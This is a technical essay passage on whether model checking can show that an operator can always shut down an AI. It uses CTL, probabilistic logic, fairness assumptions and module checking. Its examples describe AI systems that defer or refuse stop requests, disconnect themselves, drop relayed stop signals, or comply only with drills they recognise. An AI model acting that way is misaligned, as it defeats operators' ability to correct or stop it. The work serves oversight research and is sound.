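Brice contrasts a hospital elevator with a self-driving car. The elevator should reach the requested floor even if a mischievous child keeps pressing another button, so its designers should allow for anything the passengers might do. But if the car has to allow for every other driver conspiring to kill its passenger, the best policy is to leave it locked in a garage. Allowing for every possible move can rule out machines that would have been safe enough.

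Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives reasons to think that this applies to AI systems that resist shutdown. Thorstad challenges the claim that it is difficult to design a capable agent that will shut down when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. Staying switched on helps with many goals, but an agent can have several goals at once, and some of them, such as respect for people's wishes, may count in favour of shutting down. An agent that learns from a shutdown request that people urgently want to stop it also has reason to think that continuing would be harmful.

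Thorstad accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that this is weak evidence about catastrophes. The most thorough study covered a single task with no serious harm at stake, and clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

Precautions can also make an AI less useful. Thorstad's example is a training method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that makes an agent indifferent to how long it runs, so that it has no reason to prevent shutdown. In a simple game, the agent can collect coins for two moves, or press a button that extends the game to five. An ordinary agent extends the game if it would collect more coins that way. The indifferent agent chooses at random between the short and the long game, however many coins the long one offers, so it can miss out on an arbitrarily large number of coins.

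These are good reasons not to predict that an AI will resist, but weaker reasons to leave resistance out of a shutdown check, because the burden of proof is different. An argument that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe needs evidence that systems will refuse to stop. A lack of that evidence doesn't justify promising an operator that the machine can always be stopped, which requires evidence that it won't refuse. If a check fails when the AI may make any move, that shows only that shutdown depends on how the AI behaves. The engineer can then decide whether tests, training or knowledge of the AI's goals are enough to rely on.

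The drawbacks of a precaution also depend on when it applies. The indifferent agent gives up performance throughout its work. The interlock restricts the AI only after somebody has asked it to stop, so until then the AI can do its job in any way. An off switch is more like the elevator than the car in this respect. The drawback seems small in most cases, but it is larger where cutting the power is itself dangerous, as in a moving vehicle. A designer may then have to rely partly on the AI's cooperation.

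### A formula for signals that arrive

The obvious way to express the "any move" assumption in ordinary temporal logic is the formula AG(received → AF stopped). It requires that whenever the signal reaches the AI, every path from there leads to "stopped". The A in AF covers everything the AI might do, so a single helpful move is no longer enough. The check is still fast because the formula is in CTL.

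The formula is correctly false in the base model, because the AI can defer after every signal, sending the system back to "run" each time. A fairness assumption that the AI eventually complies if asked often enough would assume cooperation again. It also would not by itself make the formula true, because the AI could defer once and the operator might never press again. In the interlock model the formula is true, because the only arrow from "received" goes to "stopped". The formula therefore distinguishes the two models, whereas AG EF stopped has the same truth value in both.

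The new formula is also easier to satisfy than the earlier AG(sent → AF stopped), which is false in the interlock model because the network may drop the signal. A team that builds only the switch might reasonably prefer the new formula, since they have to make sure the machine stops when a signal arrives, but someone else is responsible for the network.

Now suppose that the AI also administers the server that relays the stop signal. The AI then chooses at "sent" whether to deliver the signal or drop it. Only an entry in the "Who chooses" column has changed, and the states and arrows are the same, so AG(received → AF stopped) is still true. But the AI can now drop every signal. If it does, the system goes from "run" to "sent" and back to "run" each time the operator presses, and the hardware switch is never triggered, even though it works.

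| Model | AG EF stopped | AG(received → AF stopped) | Can the AI avoid shutdown however often the operator presses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | true | false | yes, by deferring |
| Interlock | true | true | no, although the network may drop every signal |
| Interlock, with the AI relaying the signal | true | true | yes, by dropping every signal |

### True because nothing arrives

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, and logicians then call it vacuously true. So on a path where the signal never arrives, "if received, then stopping is inevitable" is vacuously true at every point.

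This problem also occurs in hardware verification. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example AG(req → AF ack), which means that every request is eventually acknowledged. A system that never produces a request satisfies it vacuously. The paper cites IBM researchers who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, specification or environment.

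A simple test for formulas like this one is to replace the part after the arrow with "false" and run the check again. If the formula is still true, that part was irrelevant and the original pass was vacuous. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), tests like this are now standard in commercial model checkers, but nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written checks in most agent harnesses, the software that runs an AI agent and decides when its work is complete.

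The test does not help when the AI relays the signal. Replacing AF stopped with "false" gives AG(received → false), which means that the system never reaches "received". This is false because the model still has an arrow from "sent" to "received", so the tool reports that the original pass was not vacuous. That is correct for the model as a whole, which includes paths where the signal arrives. But the AI can choose to stay on paths where the signal never arrives, and the original formula is vacuously true on all of them.

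This is because the test checks EF received, which is whether some path leads to "received". Here such a path exists only because the AI might deliver the signal. The test is meant to validate the repaired formula, but it relies on the AI's cooperation just as EF stopped did.

The other ways of modelling the AI can produce empty guarantees too. Carey and Everitt define a weaker form of obedience, P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, which requires only that the AI never actually ignores a request. An AI that prevents every request satisfies it. In one of Moon and Varshney's runs, a language model helping to write a specification left a field empty, so a condition on that field's contents was true in every reachable state. The specification passed all three of their quality checks, including one for vacuity. Brice finds games in which no response meets a strict standard of rationality, so "every rational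 response is safe" is true because no response is rational. Brice instead checks the responses that come as close as possible to being rational.

Carey and Everitt's full definition of obedience avoids the problem with do(H = 0) by considering what follows when a request is made to happen. The equivalent in the shutdown model is to start at "sent", just after the operator has pressed, and check whether shutdown is inevitable. It isn't, because the AI can drop the signal, so AG(sent → AF stopped) correctly fails. However, it also fails in the ordinary interlock model, where the AI has no choices and the only fault is a bad line. An engineer who saw only these two results could not tell which machine needed a better cable and which had an AI that could block its own off switch.

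Moving the test back to "sent" also leaves out anything the AI does earlier, such as persuading the operator not to press. That is why Carey and Everitt require vigilance as well as obedience. The formula protects the operator only if the AI cannot prevent the event before the arrow. Whether the AI can prevent "received" depends on who controls the move from "sent", and CTL cannot express that.

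## Paths that need luck or fairness

Signals also get lost by accident, as when a relay restarts or a router discards a packet, and the operator has to press again. In the interlock model, a lost signal is the only thing that can go wrong once the operator starts pressing, since the switch cuts the power as soon as a signal arrives. AG EF stopped is true there because the network may deliver a signal, however unlikely that is.

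An engineer can defend this result by assigning a probability to each delivery, or by assuming only that a line with endless chances to deliver will eventually deliver. Computer scientists call the second a fairness assumption, and a theorem about it is the best argument for AG EF stopped. Both approaches are reasonable for a network but much less reasonable for an AI.

### Putting probabilities on the arrows

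A Markov chain is a transition system in which every arrow has a probability and the arrows leaving each state add up to 1. To turn the shutdown model into a Markov chain we have to settle what the operator does, so suppose the operator presses at every opportunity. Suppose also that the network delivers each signal with probability 0.9, whatever happened to the earlier ones. (An operator could randomize too, but that matters mainly when several choosers move at once.)

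In a finite Markov chain, EF p is true exactly when the probability of reaching p is above zero, even if it is only one in a billion. A path that reaches p does so in finitely many steps, and the probability of taking those steps is the product of the probabilities on its arrows, which is positive. If no path reaches p, the probability is zero. When some choices are still open, as the operator's are in the original model, EF p means only that some way of making those choices gives a probability above zero.

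*The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) defines a logic, PCTL, that makes the number explicit. It takes CTL and replaces "some path" and "every path" with an operator that compares a probability with a bound:

- P>0(F p): the probability of reaching p is above zero.
- P≥0.99(F p): the probability of reaching p is at least 0.99.
- P=1(F p): the system reaches p almost surely, meaning with probability 1.

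Dantas and colleagues allow PCTL formulas, as well as linear-time and CTL ones, in their definition of a safety property for an agent's plan.

In an exercise in *Quantitative Logics*, Jansen (2013) pairs EF with P>0 and asks students for the counterpart of AF and whether such pairings are always exact. The natural counterpart of AF is P=1, but the match is not exact. In the interlock model with a persistent operator, AF stopped is false because on one path the network drops every signal. That path has probability zero, so P=1(F stopped) is true.

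In a finite Markov chain, AG EF p guarantees that the chain almost surely reaches a state where p is true, while EF p alone guarantees only a probability above zero. *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL* (2018) gives the standard fact behind this: a finite Markov chain almost surely enters a group of states that it never leaves, and then almost surely visits every state in the group infinitely often. If AG EF p is true, each of these groups must contain a state where p is true, because the chain could never reach p from a group without one.

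In the cut-off model, suppose an AI that receives the signal complies with probability 0.5, defers with probability 0.4 and disconnects itself with probability 0.1. Deferring only postpones the outcome, so the operator eventually succeeds with probability 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and otherwise loses control for good. EF stopped is therefore true at "run", but AG EF stopped is false. A better line would bring the outcome sooner without changing the 0.83.

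Lecture slides for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, contain a similar calculation. A process succeeds with probability 0.98, tries again with probability 0.01 and fails with probability 0.01. Its chance of succeeding without a failure is 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.98 + 0.01² × 0.98 + …, or 98/99.

### Three machines and a persistent operator

In the interlock model, each press fails with probability 0.1, so three presses in a row all fail with probability 0.001. In the base model, a press works only if the signal arrives and the AI complies. If the AI complies half the time, each press works with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

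Now take an AI that becomes less willing to shut down with each press. If the signal from the nth press arrives, the AI complies with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is a half on the first press and a quarter on the second. The table gives the probability that each system is still running.

| Machine | After 1 press | After 3 presses | After 10 presses | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0000000001 | 0 |
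| Base, AI complies half the time | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Base, AI complies with probability 2⁻ⁿ | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

An AI that ignores half of all stop requests is hardly a good product, but an operator with time for ten presses would fail to stop it only about once in 400 attempts. The increasingly unwilling AI is a different matter. The probability that it never stops is

(1 − 0.9/2) × (1 − 0.9/4) × (1 − 0.9/8) × … ≈ 0.34.

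Every press has some chance of working, so at every point some path still leads to "stopped", and AG EF stopped is true. But the chances shrink so fast that they add up to only 0.9 over infinitely many presses, which leaves a positive probability that none works. An operator who has failed ten times has less than one chance in a thousand of ever succeeding. If the chance of compliance fell more slowly, to 1/n on the nth press, the chances would add up to infinity and the operator would almost surely succeed.

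The result about finite chains doesn't apply to the unwilling AI because that AI's behaviour depends on how many times the operator has pressed. An accurate model needs a separate "received" state for each press, so it has infinitely many states.

A test that makes one shutdown request per trial gives the same result for both AIs in the table, because each complies with half of the first requests it receives. To tell them apart, a tester would have to keep asking after a refusal.

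The interlock's 0.001 also depends on the assumption that one lost signal doesn't make the next loss more likely. If a digger has cut the cable, three presses are no better than one. An engineer can investigate this assumption by sending test signals and looking at past outages. Treating an AI's refusals as independent is harder to justify, because they may be a response to the requests.

### Weak and strong fairness

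Often nobody knows the probabilities. A fairness assumption does without them by ruling out certain infinite paths as unrealistic. Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, compare a dozen versions from the literature. Applied to single transitions, the two main kinds are these:

- A path is weakly fair to a transition if, whenever the transition is available continuously from some point on, the path takes it infinitely often.
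- A path is strongly fair to a transition if, whenever the transition is available infinitely often, the path takes it infinitely often.

Strong fairness implies weak fairness, since anything available continuously is also available infinitely often.

Weak fairness rules out an operator who waits at "run" forever, because "press" is available the whole time. But it allows an AI that defers every time, because "comply" is available only at "received" and each deferral sends the system back to "run", so "comply" is never continuously available. Weak fairness also allows a network that drops every signal, for the same reason. Excluding these paths requires strong fairness.

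RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Advanced model checking* note that a Markov chain that visits a state infinitely often is almost surely strongly fair to the transitions leaving it. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that, for all finite systems and many infinite ones, a system reaches its goal under strong fairness exactly when it reaches the goal with probability 1 for every way of giving its transitions positive probabilities. In a finite model, a persistent operator would therefore almost surely get a signal through, whether the network delivers 90% of signals or one in a million.

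### The best argument for AG EF

Suppose a finite transition system satisfies AG EF p at its starting state. Then every path from there that is strongly fair to every transition reaches p. The proof is short:

1. The path is infinite but the system has only finitely many states, so some state s occurs on the path infinitely often.
2. The system can reach s, so by AG EF p there are states s = u₀, u₁, …, uₖ, each with an arrow to the next, such that p is true at uₖ.
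3. Since u₀ occurs infinitely often, the transition from u₀ to u₁ is available infinitely often. By strong fairness the path takes it infinitely often, so u₁ also occurs infinitely often.
4. The same reasoning carries over from u₁ to u₂ and so on up to uₖ. The path therefore reaches p.

This gives AG EF stopped a much stronger meaning. Someone who uses the formula can answer all the complaints about EF by saying they never meant to rely on a single lucky path. They meant that shutdown always remains available and that a system which keeps getting the chance to stop will eventually stop. This reply is correct in a finite model with strong fairness throughout.

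For a permanent state such as "stopped", the converse also holds. If AG EF stopped is false, the system can enter a state from which no path leads to "stopped", and no fairness assumption can then make it stop. Van Glabbeek and Höfner use "full fairness" to mean treating a goal as inevitable whenever it satisfies AG EF, and they describe this as the strongest conceivable notion of fairness. So an engineer who treats AG EF stopped as a guarantee of shutdown is assuming full fairness of every chooser in the model.

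The theorem assumes a finite model. Van Glabbeek and Höfner's general version instead assumes that every infinite path that misses the goal contains a loop. The accurate model of the increasingly unwilling AI violates this condition. It has a new set of states for each press, so a path on which the AI always defers never returns to the same state. Each chance to comply comes up only once, and strong fairness does not require a transition that is available only once to be taken.

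A language-model agent has the same problem if we take its whole transcript as its state, because the transcript grows with every step and no state recurs. Merging the transcripts into four states creates the loops, and strong fairness then becomes a substantial assumption. The AI's first refusal and its fiftieth now count as the same situation, and strong fairness assumes that an AI which keeps returning to that situation will eventually choose differently. Van Glabbeek and Höfner mention a similar drawback, that unfolding a looping system into a tree with the same behaviour can make a path fair when it was previously unfair to a transition.

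### Whose fairness can we assume?

The theorem asks for fairness from everybody, but the reasons for assuming it vary a good deal from one chooser to another.

A scheduler, which decides which process runs next, is the easiest case because an engineer can build it to be fair, but strong fairness can take a lot of memory. Van Glabbeek and Höfner give the example of a clerk who serves several windows in turn. If the customers at one window always arrive just after the clerk has started with someone else and leave before their turn, the clerk never serves them, so serving the windows in turn isn't strongly fair. A strongly fair rule for n windows needs at least n! states of memory, while a weakly fair one needs only n. For ten windows, that is at least 3,628,800 states compared with 10. A designer whose stop requests can appear and vanish in this way might do better to make each request stay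 until the scheduler has dealt with it.

Fairness is a plausible assumption for an unreliable line, and sometimes a necessary one. The alternating bit protocol sends each message repeatedly until an acknowledgement comes back. If the line may lose every message forever, no such protocol is correct, and a model checker would report that failure instead of any real mistakes in the design. Van Glabbeek and Höfner count this as a case where assuming fairness is justified. The assumption is less convincing if someone might jam the line. If the AI relays the stop signal, strong fairness for "deliver" becomes an assumption about the AI.

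Fairness is an odd requirement to place on the operator. It would mean that an operator who keeps having the chance to press eventually does, whether or not they want the system to stop. Combined with fairness for everyone else, it would make shutdown inevitable, which is the problem with AF stopped. The important question is whether pressing repeatedly would work, so persistence is better treated as a plan the operator may adopt. The plan may still fail in practice if the operator falls asleep, goes home or is persuaded by the AI's reasons for continuing.

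*Fair Quantitative Games* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) makes the difference precise for games between a controller and its environment. If fairness applies to the controller, the controller wins only by achieving its objective while playing fairly. If fairness applies to the environment, the controller also wins whenever the environment plays unfairly. With the operator as controller and the AI as part of the environment, a run on which the AI defers shutdown forever would count as a win for the operator, although the operator presumably would not consider it one.

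Strong fairness for "comply" therefore assumes what the check was supposed to establish, because it rules out an AI that refuses every stop request. Van Glabbeek and Höfner give an example that is almost the base model with different names. Bob keeps telephoning Alice, and each time she can either answer or do something else, such as eat an apple. Under every fairness notion in their survey, Alice eventually answers, but in real life she may not want to talk to Bob. They conclude that fairness assumptions are unwarranted by default. *Justness* (2019) restates this view and describes fairness as the postulate that activities which can happen often enough will happen.

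No finite amount of testing could refute the assumption either. Any finite sequence of events can continue as a strongly fair path, and van Glabbeek and Höfner require this of every sensible notion of fairness. An AI that has deferred shutdown a million times could still comply on the next request and regularly after that, so its record can't disprove a developer's promise that it is strongly fair.

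An engineer could have a good reason to expect the AI to comply, such as a training method that makes it indifferent to shutdown. In that case, the evidence for compliance is the training method or other reason, and the engineer should examine it directly.

### Fair network, unfair AI

We now assume fairness only where it is plausible. The operator presses at every opportunity and the network is strongly fair, but we assume nothing about the AI.

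In the interlock model, the system stops. If it didn't, the operator would press infinitely often, so the system would be at "sent" infinitely often. Strong fairness would then make the network deliver, and the only arrow from "received" leads to "stopped".

In the base model, the system may run forever even if the operator is persistent and the network is strongly fair. The network could drop every other signal and deliver the rest, while the AI defers each time a signal arrives. AG EF stopped is true in both models, and both would stop if we also assumed that the AI was fair.

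The switch itself needs a much weaker assumption, that a system with a possible next step eventually takes one. Van Glabbeek and Höfner call this progress, and CTL already includes it by considering only infinite paths. Their justness assumption extends progress to systems with independent parts. In their example, Alice and Bob make endless calls to each other in London while someone in Paris has a croissant to eat. The calls can't delay the eating, so justness implies that the person in Paris eventually eats the croissant. Justness gives a similar reason to expect a power switch on its own circuit to work whatever the AI is doing, but not if the switch has to wait for software that the AI runs.

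Even where fairness is a reasonable assumption, it gives no deadline. A strongly fair network may drop a billion signals before it delivers one. In an energy game, moves add to or draw on a reserve, and the controller wins if some finite starting reserve is enough to ensure that the reserve never runs out. Anand and colleagues show that the controller wins from exactly the same states with or without the assumption that the environment is fair. If every round before shutdown uses one unit, a fair network can drop signals until any finite reserve is gone and only then start delivering them.

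Probabilities are more useful here, and PCTL can include a limit on the number of steps. Seven steps allow three presses of the interlock, so the system with the interlock stops within seven steps with probability 0.999. For the base model with an AI that complies half the time, the probability is about 0.70.

### Weak, strong cyclic and strong plans

Researchers in automated planning reached the same distinctions by a different route. They consider an agent whose actions may have several possible outcomes, and look for a plan, which is a policy for reaching a goal. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking*, define three grades:

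- A weak plan has a chance of reaching the goal.
- A strong cyclic plan works by trial and error. Each execution always retains the possibility of finishing, and if it finishes, it has reached the goal.
- A strong plan is guaranteed to reach the goal.

Once the plan has fixed the agent's choices, the weak, strong cyclic and strong grades correspond to EF, AG EF and AF respectively. Daniele, Traverso and Vardi had already expressed all three in temporal logic in an earlier paper, *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (1999).

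In the shutdown model the operator is the planner, and the obvious plan is to press whenever the system is at "run".

| Model | Best description of the plan "always press" |
|---|---|
| Cut-off | weak |
| Base | strong cyclic |
| Interlock | strong cyclic |
| Wired | strong |

This is more informative than AG EF stopped alone because it separates the wired model from the interlock, but it still gives the base model and the interlock the same grade. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) helps explain why. It proves that a plan is strong cyclic exactly when it reaches the goal on every fair path with all uncertain outcomes treated as fair, and strong exactly when it reaches the goal with all of them treated as adversarial. A strong plan also has a limit on its number of steps. The operator's plan depends on a line that is probably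 fair and an AI that may not be, so neither assumption fits both.

Rodriguez and colleagues call it a "critical limitation" that ordinary planners build such assumptions in and cannot combine them. One remedy is to label each action as fair or adversarial. For a given plan, we can then work backwards from the goal, much as in the search for EF, and mark the states from which the plan succeeds:

- Mark every goal state.
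- If the action at a state is fair, mark the state when at least one outcome leads to a marked state.
- If the action is adversarial, mark the state only when all outcomes lead to marked states.

We can treat the network's move as fair and the AI's as adversarial. In the interlock model, the search marks "stopped", then "received", "sent" and "run", so the plan works. In the base model, it marks only "stopped". It can't mark "received" because one of the AI's moves there leads back to "run", which is unmarked, and no other state can be marked before "received" is. This is the first check to use information about who controls each step, although the engineer still has to supply the labels.

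In a small example from the same paper, a plan's success depends on which action is labeled fair. From the start, an action a leads to one of two intermediate states. From either of them, an action b leads to the goal or back to the start. The only possible plan succeeds if b is fair, even when a is adversarial. If only a is fair, the plan fails because b can lead back to the start every time. Likewise, making the network fairer doesn't help if the AI always defers.

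Fairness labels can also be conditional. Rodriguez and colleagues write A/B for the assumption that the actions in A are fair provided that the actions in B happen only finitely often. They developed this partly for numerical problems, where repeatedly reducing a quantity eventually brings it to zero unless something keeps increasing it. A conditional label would suit a stop line that is reliable as long as nobody keeps changing its settings. If A contains "send a signal" and B contains "the AI reconfigures the relay", the fairness assumption no longer applies when the AI keeps reconfiguring the relay, which an engineer who labelled the line simply as fair would overlook.

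### Where fairness misleads planners

Chance and strong fairness lead to the same plans when the goal is just to reach a certain state. But Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019) show in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* that the two are not interchangeable when the goal involves a pattern of events over time.

The counterexample has three states in a row: left, middle and right. From either end the system moves to the middle, and from the middle it may go either way. The goal is to be at the left and then at the left again two steps later. If the system chooses at random, it achieves this almost surely. But it could instead repeat the cycle left, middle, right, middle forever. Every transition then occurs infinitely often, so the path is strongly fair, but it never achieves the goal.

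Something similar could happen with an off switch that guards against accidental presses by acting only when two signals arrive in a row. If the line delivers each signal with probability 0.9, it will almost surely deliver two in a row eventually. Strong fairness alone doesn't guarantee this, because a line that alternates between delivering and dropping signals is strongly fair but never delivers two in a row.

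The result can even depend on how the engineer draws the model. The engineer could add one bit of memory to record whether the previous signal arrived. The alternating line then counts as unfair, because it always drops the signal in the state "sent, previous signal arrived". Assuming strong fairness in this larger model rules out the alternating line, so the check succeeds. The bit was added only to track the goal, but it also strengthened the assumption about the line.

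Aminof and colleagues found this error in three published planning papers, including one by De Giacomo and Rubin themselves. The algorithms combined the original problem with a device that tracked progress towards the goal, then assumed that the combination was fair. That assumption is correct when outcomes are random, but not when they are only strongly fair. So even when everyone agrees that a line is fair, an engineer has to specify whether "fair" means that losses are random or only that neither outcome stops occurring.

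### Building fairness into the logic

CTL formulas cannot express a condition such as "only consider paths on which the network is strongly fair". Fair CTL therefore keeps the same formulas but builds the condition into the meaning of the operators, so that A means "on every fair path" and E means "on some fair path".

AG EF stopped keeps its truth value under this change, because any finite route to "stopped" can continue as a fair path. The change does affect formulas that contain AF. With strong fairness for all transitions, AF stopped becomes true at "run" in the base, interlock and wired models, as the theorem implies. AG(received → AF stopped) also becomes true in the base model, where it was false in ordinary CTL because the AI could keep deferring. Someone who reads only the list of verified formulas could not tell that this result depends on the fairness setting.

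Linear-time logic can state the assumption about the line explicitly. For an operator who always presses, we can write (GF sent → GF received) → F stopped, where GF means "infinitely often". This means that if repeated sending leads to repeated delivery, the system eventually stops. The formula is true in the interlock model and false in the base model.

Alur and colleagues attach the fairness assumption to a particular player. Their logic ATL has a strategic quantifier, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, which means that the coalition C has a strategy that makes the formula after the quantifier true, whatever the other players do. In Fair ATL, each fairness constraint consists of a player and some of that player's moves. A coalition must use strategies that respect its members' constraints, and it may assume that the other players respect theirs.

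Their example is a train that asks a controller for permission to enter a crossing. The controller can grant the request, refuse it or delay the decision, and a refusal puts the train back where it started. Without fairness, the train cannot ensure that it gets in. If the controller must be strongly fair about granting requests, the train succeeds by asking again after each refusal. Weak fairness isn't enough, because the option to grant disappears every time the controller refuses.

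The operator is in the same position as the train, except that two other parties, the network and the AI, can block the request. With the strong-fairness constraint (network, deliver), ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped is true at "run" in the interlock model but false in the base model, where it becomes true only if we also add (AI, comply).

These constraints make the check slower. Alur and colleagues show that checking ATL takes linear time in the size of the model without fairness, and polynomial time with weak fairness. With strong fairness, their method takes time exponential in the number of constraints. A shutdown model may need only one or two, so this seems manageable. If somebody later moves the relay onto a server that the AI administers, the engineer has to replace (network, deliver) with (AI, deliver), which a reviewer is much more likely to question.

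## Testing the formula against every environment

*Module Checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1996) describes two versions of a vending machine that boils water and then serves either tea or coffee. The first picks the drink itself, in a way the model leaves open. The second asks the customer and serves whatever the customer picks. The first is a closed system because it makes all its own choices, while the second is an open system because its environment, here the line of customers, makes some of them.

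The two machines have the same states and arrows, so they unfold into the same tree of possible executions, and an ordinary model checker returns "true" for AG EF tea on both. But if no customer likes tea, the second machine never serves any, so Kupferman and Vardi count the formula as true of the first machine and false of the second. Their later paper *Robust Satisfaction* (1999) gives the example of a cash machine that should always be able to receive money eventually. The machine passes an ordinary check, but if every customer only withdraws, it never receives a deposit.

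The first vending machine might also pick coffee every time. The formula would still be true of it, because "true" means only that tea always remains one of its options. Kupferman and Vardi accept this for choices made inside the system but not for choices made outside it. The result for shutdown will therefore depend on which choosers we put outside the system.

### Deleting branches

Kupferman and Vardi's test, which they call module checking, has three steps:

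1. Split the states into system states, where the system chooses the next move, and environment states, where the environment does.
2. Unfold the model into its tree. At every node that stands for an environment state, the environment may delete any of the branches, provided that at least one remains. It may not delete anything at a system state.
3. The model passes if the formula is true in every tree that the environment can produce in this way.

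The environment may delete different branches on different visits to the same state. The customers could accept tea once and then always refuse it, so even the small drink machine has infinitely many possible trees. The environment also fixes all its deletions before anyone evaluates the formula, which amounts to an irrevocable strategy.

The environment must leave at least one branch, so it cannot halt the system by refusing to move. An engineer who worries that an AI will freeze when a stop signal arrives must therefore model freezing as a move, with an arrow from "received" back to itself.

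The tree with no deletions is one of the trees in step 3. So a model that passes module checking also passes the ordinary check, but a model can pass the ordinary check and fail module checking.

### The AI as the environment

In the examples so far, the machine is the system and the people who use it are the environment. If we copied that division, the operator would be the environment and the AI would be part of the system. AG EF stopped would then fail in all four shutdown models, because the operator could delete every "press". The check would also not cover an AI that refuses, because the system keeps all its moves. For shutdown, we need the operator in the system and the AI as the environment.

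In the base model, the AI controls the state "received", where it can comply or defer. Suppose it deletes "comply" on every visit. The remaining tree has no branch to "stopped", so EF stopped is false at "run", and AG EF stopped is also false. The ordinary check returned "true" for AG EF stopped on the same graph.

Nobody has to search infinitely many trees to find this out. Kupferman and Vardi show that it is enough to change one line of the backward search for EF p:

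- X₀ = the states where p is true
- Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ together with every system state that has at least one arrow into Xₖ, and every environment state whose arrows all lead into Xₖ

EF p passes if the starting state is in the final set, and AG EF p passes if every reachable state is. ATL gives the same answer for AG EF formulas. The search works like the one for plans with fair and adversarial actions, with the AI's moves treated as adversarial. In the base model, it again adds no states beyond "stopped".

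The table gives the results for AG EF stopped, first with only the AI deleting branches and then with the network deleting them too.

| Model | Ordinary check | AI deletes | AI and network delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | true | false | false |
| Interlock | true | true | false |
| Interlock, with the AI relaying the signal | true | false | false |
| Wired | true | true | true |
| Cut-off | false | false | false |

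The third row improves on AG(received → AF stopped), which was true even when the AI could drop every signal on its way to the switch. Module checking returns "false" there because the AI can delete "deliver" on every visit to "sent".

In the "AI deletes" column, "true" means that whatever the AI does, the operator and the network always have a route to "stopped". It still depends on the network, which may drop signals. If the operator and the network are also strongly fair, the system stops, and we need no fairness assumption about the AI. The proof is much like the earlier one for AG EF under strong fairness, except that at a state the AI controls, every move leads closer to "stopped", so the AI's choice doesn't matter.

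The formula is the same in every cell of the table. The division into system and environment is part of the model, so a list of verified formulas that includes AG EF stopped is incomplete unless it records who was allowed to delete branches.

### What the stronger check costs

For EF p and AG EF p, module checking takes linear time, as the ordinary check does. So if it is feasible to check AG EF stopped the ordinary way, it is also feasible to check it against an AI that deletes branches.

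Other CTL formulas can take much longer to check. Module checking for CTL as a whole is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time grows exponentially, here with the length of the formula. This makes it as hard as deciding whether any model satisfies a given CTL formula. To prove this, Kupferman and Vardi attach to each state a "ghost", an environment state with one arrow to "heaven", where some fact q is true, and another to "hell", where q is false. The environment can delete either arrow, which in effect sets whether q is true at that point in the tree. Finding deletions that make a formula true then amounts to finding a model that satisfies it.

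For a fixed formula, the time needed to check it against every environment grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Formulas that quantify only over all paths, such as AG(sent → AF stopped), need no new check because they have the same truth value with or without an environment that deletes branches.

In the journal version of *Module checking*, Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (2001) present it as good news that existing tools can check universal formulas, EF and AG EF correctly, either as they are or with an easy adjustment. AG EF stopped needs the adjustment, because an unadjusted tool returns "true" for the base model.

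### Assumptions about the environment

A test against every environment can be too strict. The interlock fails when the network can delete branches, because the network may then drop every signal forever, which is unlikely on a line that nobody is attacking. In *Module Checking Revisited* (1997), Kupferman and Vardi let the engineer state an assumption about the environment and consider only the trees that satisfy it. Their example is a machine that sells ham and cheese sandwiches, where it may help the designers to know that the machine is in a vegetarian village. Checking ψ under the assumption φ is the same as module checking the formula φ → ψ, so for CTL in general it is no harder than module checking without an assumption.

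For a stop line, a suitable assumption is AG(sent → EF received), meaning the network always leaves at least one path from a sent signal to its delivery. When the AI and the network both delete branches, the interlock passes under this assumption, but the base model still fails. The interlock also passes when the AI relays the signal, but in that case the assumption is about the AI, so a reviewer should reject it.

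The same paper considers environments with incomplete information, such as the sandwich customers who don't know whether the ham is fresh. Such an environment must delete the same branches in any two situations that look the same to it and have the same visible history. This leaves fewer possible deletions, so the system is more likely to pass.

Suppose the operator sends drills as well as real stop requests, and the AI complies with every drill. If it can tell the two apart, it can still remove "comply" from its options at every real request. If a drill always looks exactly like a real request, including everything that led up to it, an AI that complies with every drill must also comply with the real requests. For CTL, the time this kind of check takes can grow exponentially with the size of the model, even when the formula is fixed.

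### An AI that tosses a coin

So far, the environment could only delete branches. A real AI also has a private internal state and may behave unpredictably, so a single step of the rest of the system can lead to several versions of the next situation. Kupferman and Vardi say that a system robustly satisfies a formula if the formula is true no matter what other system runs alongside it, including a nondeterministic one.

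We can adapt their cash-machine example to shutdown. Take the base model with a reliable line, and let X mean "at the next state". Now consider this formula at "sent":

AX EX stopped ∨ AX EX run

The formula is true if either every next state can lead directly to "stopped" or every next state can lead directly to "run". The only next state is "received", and the AI must leave itself at least one move there, so one of the two halves is true whatever moves it deletes. But suppose the AI tosses a coin while the signal is on its way and privately decides to comply on heads and defer on tails. There are now two versions of "received", one leading only to "stopped" and the other only to "run", so both halves are false.

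Kupferman and Vardi prove that this extra freedom makes no difference to formulas that are purely universal or purely existential, such as EF stopped. AG EF stopped is neither, so their theorem does not cover it, but a short argument gives the same result. If a coin-tossing AI makes AG EF stopped false, the tree contains a node from which no branch leads to "stopped". Removing duplicate branches, while keeping those that lead to that node, gives a tree that the AI could have produced by deletion alone. AG EF stopped is still false in this tree, because removing branches cannot create a path from that node to "stopped".

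The linear-time check is therefore enough for AG EF stopped, even against an AI that behaves randomly. For CTL formulas in general, checking robust satisfaction can take time exponential in the size of the model. Kupferman and Vardi also show that if any environment makes a formula false, some finite environment does too. An AI with unlimited memory therefore can't make a formula false unless an AI with enough finite memory could also do so.

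### Models that contain too much

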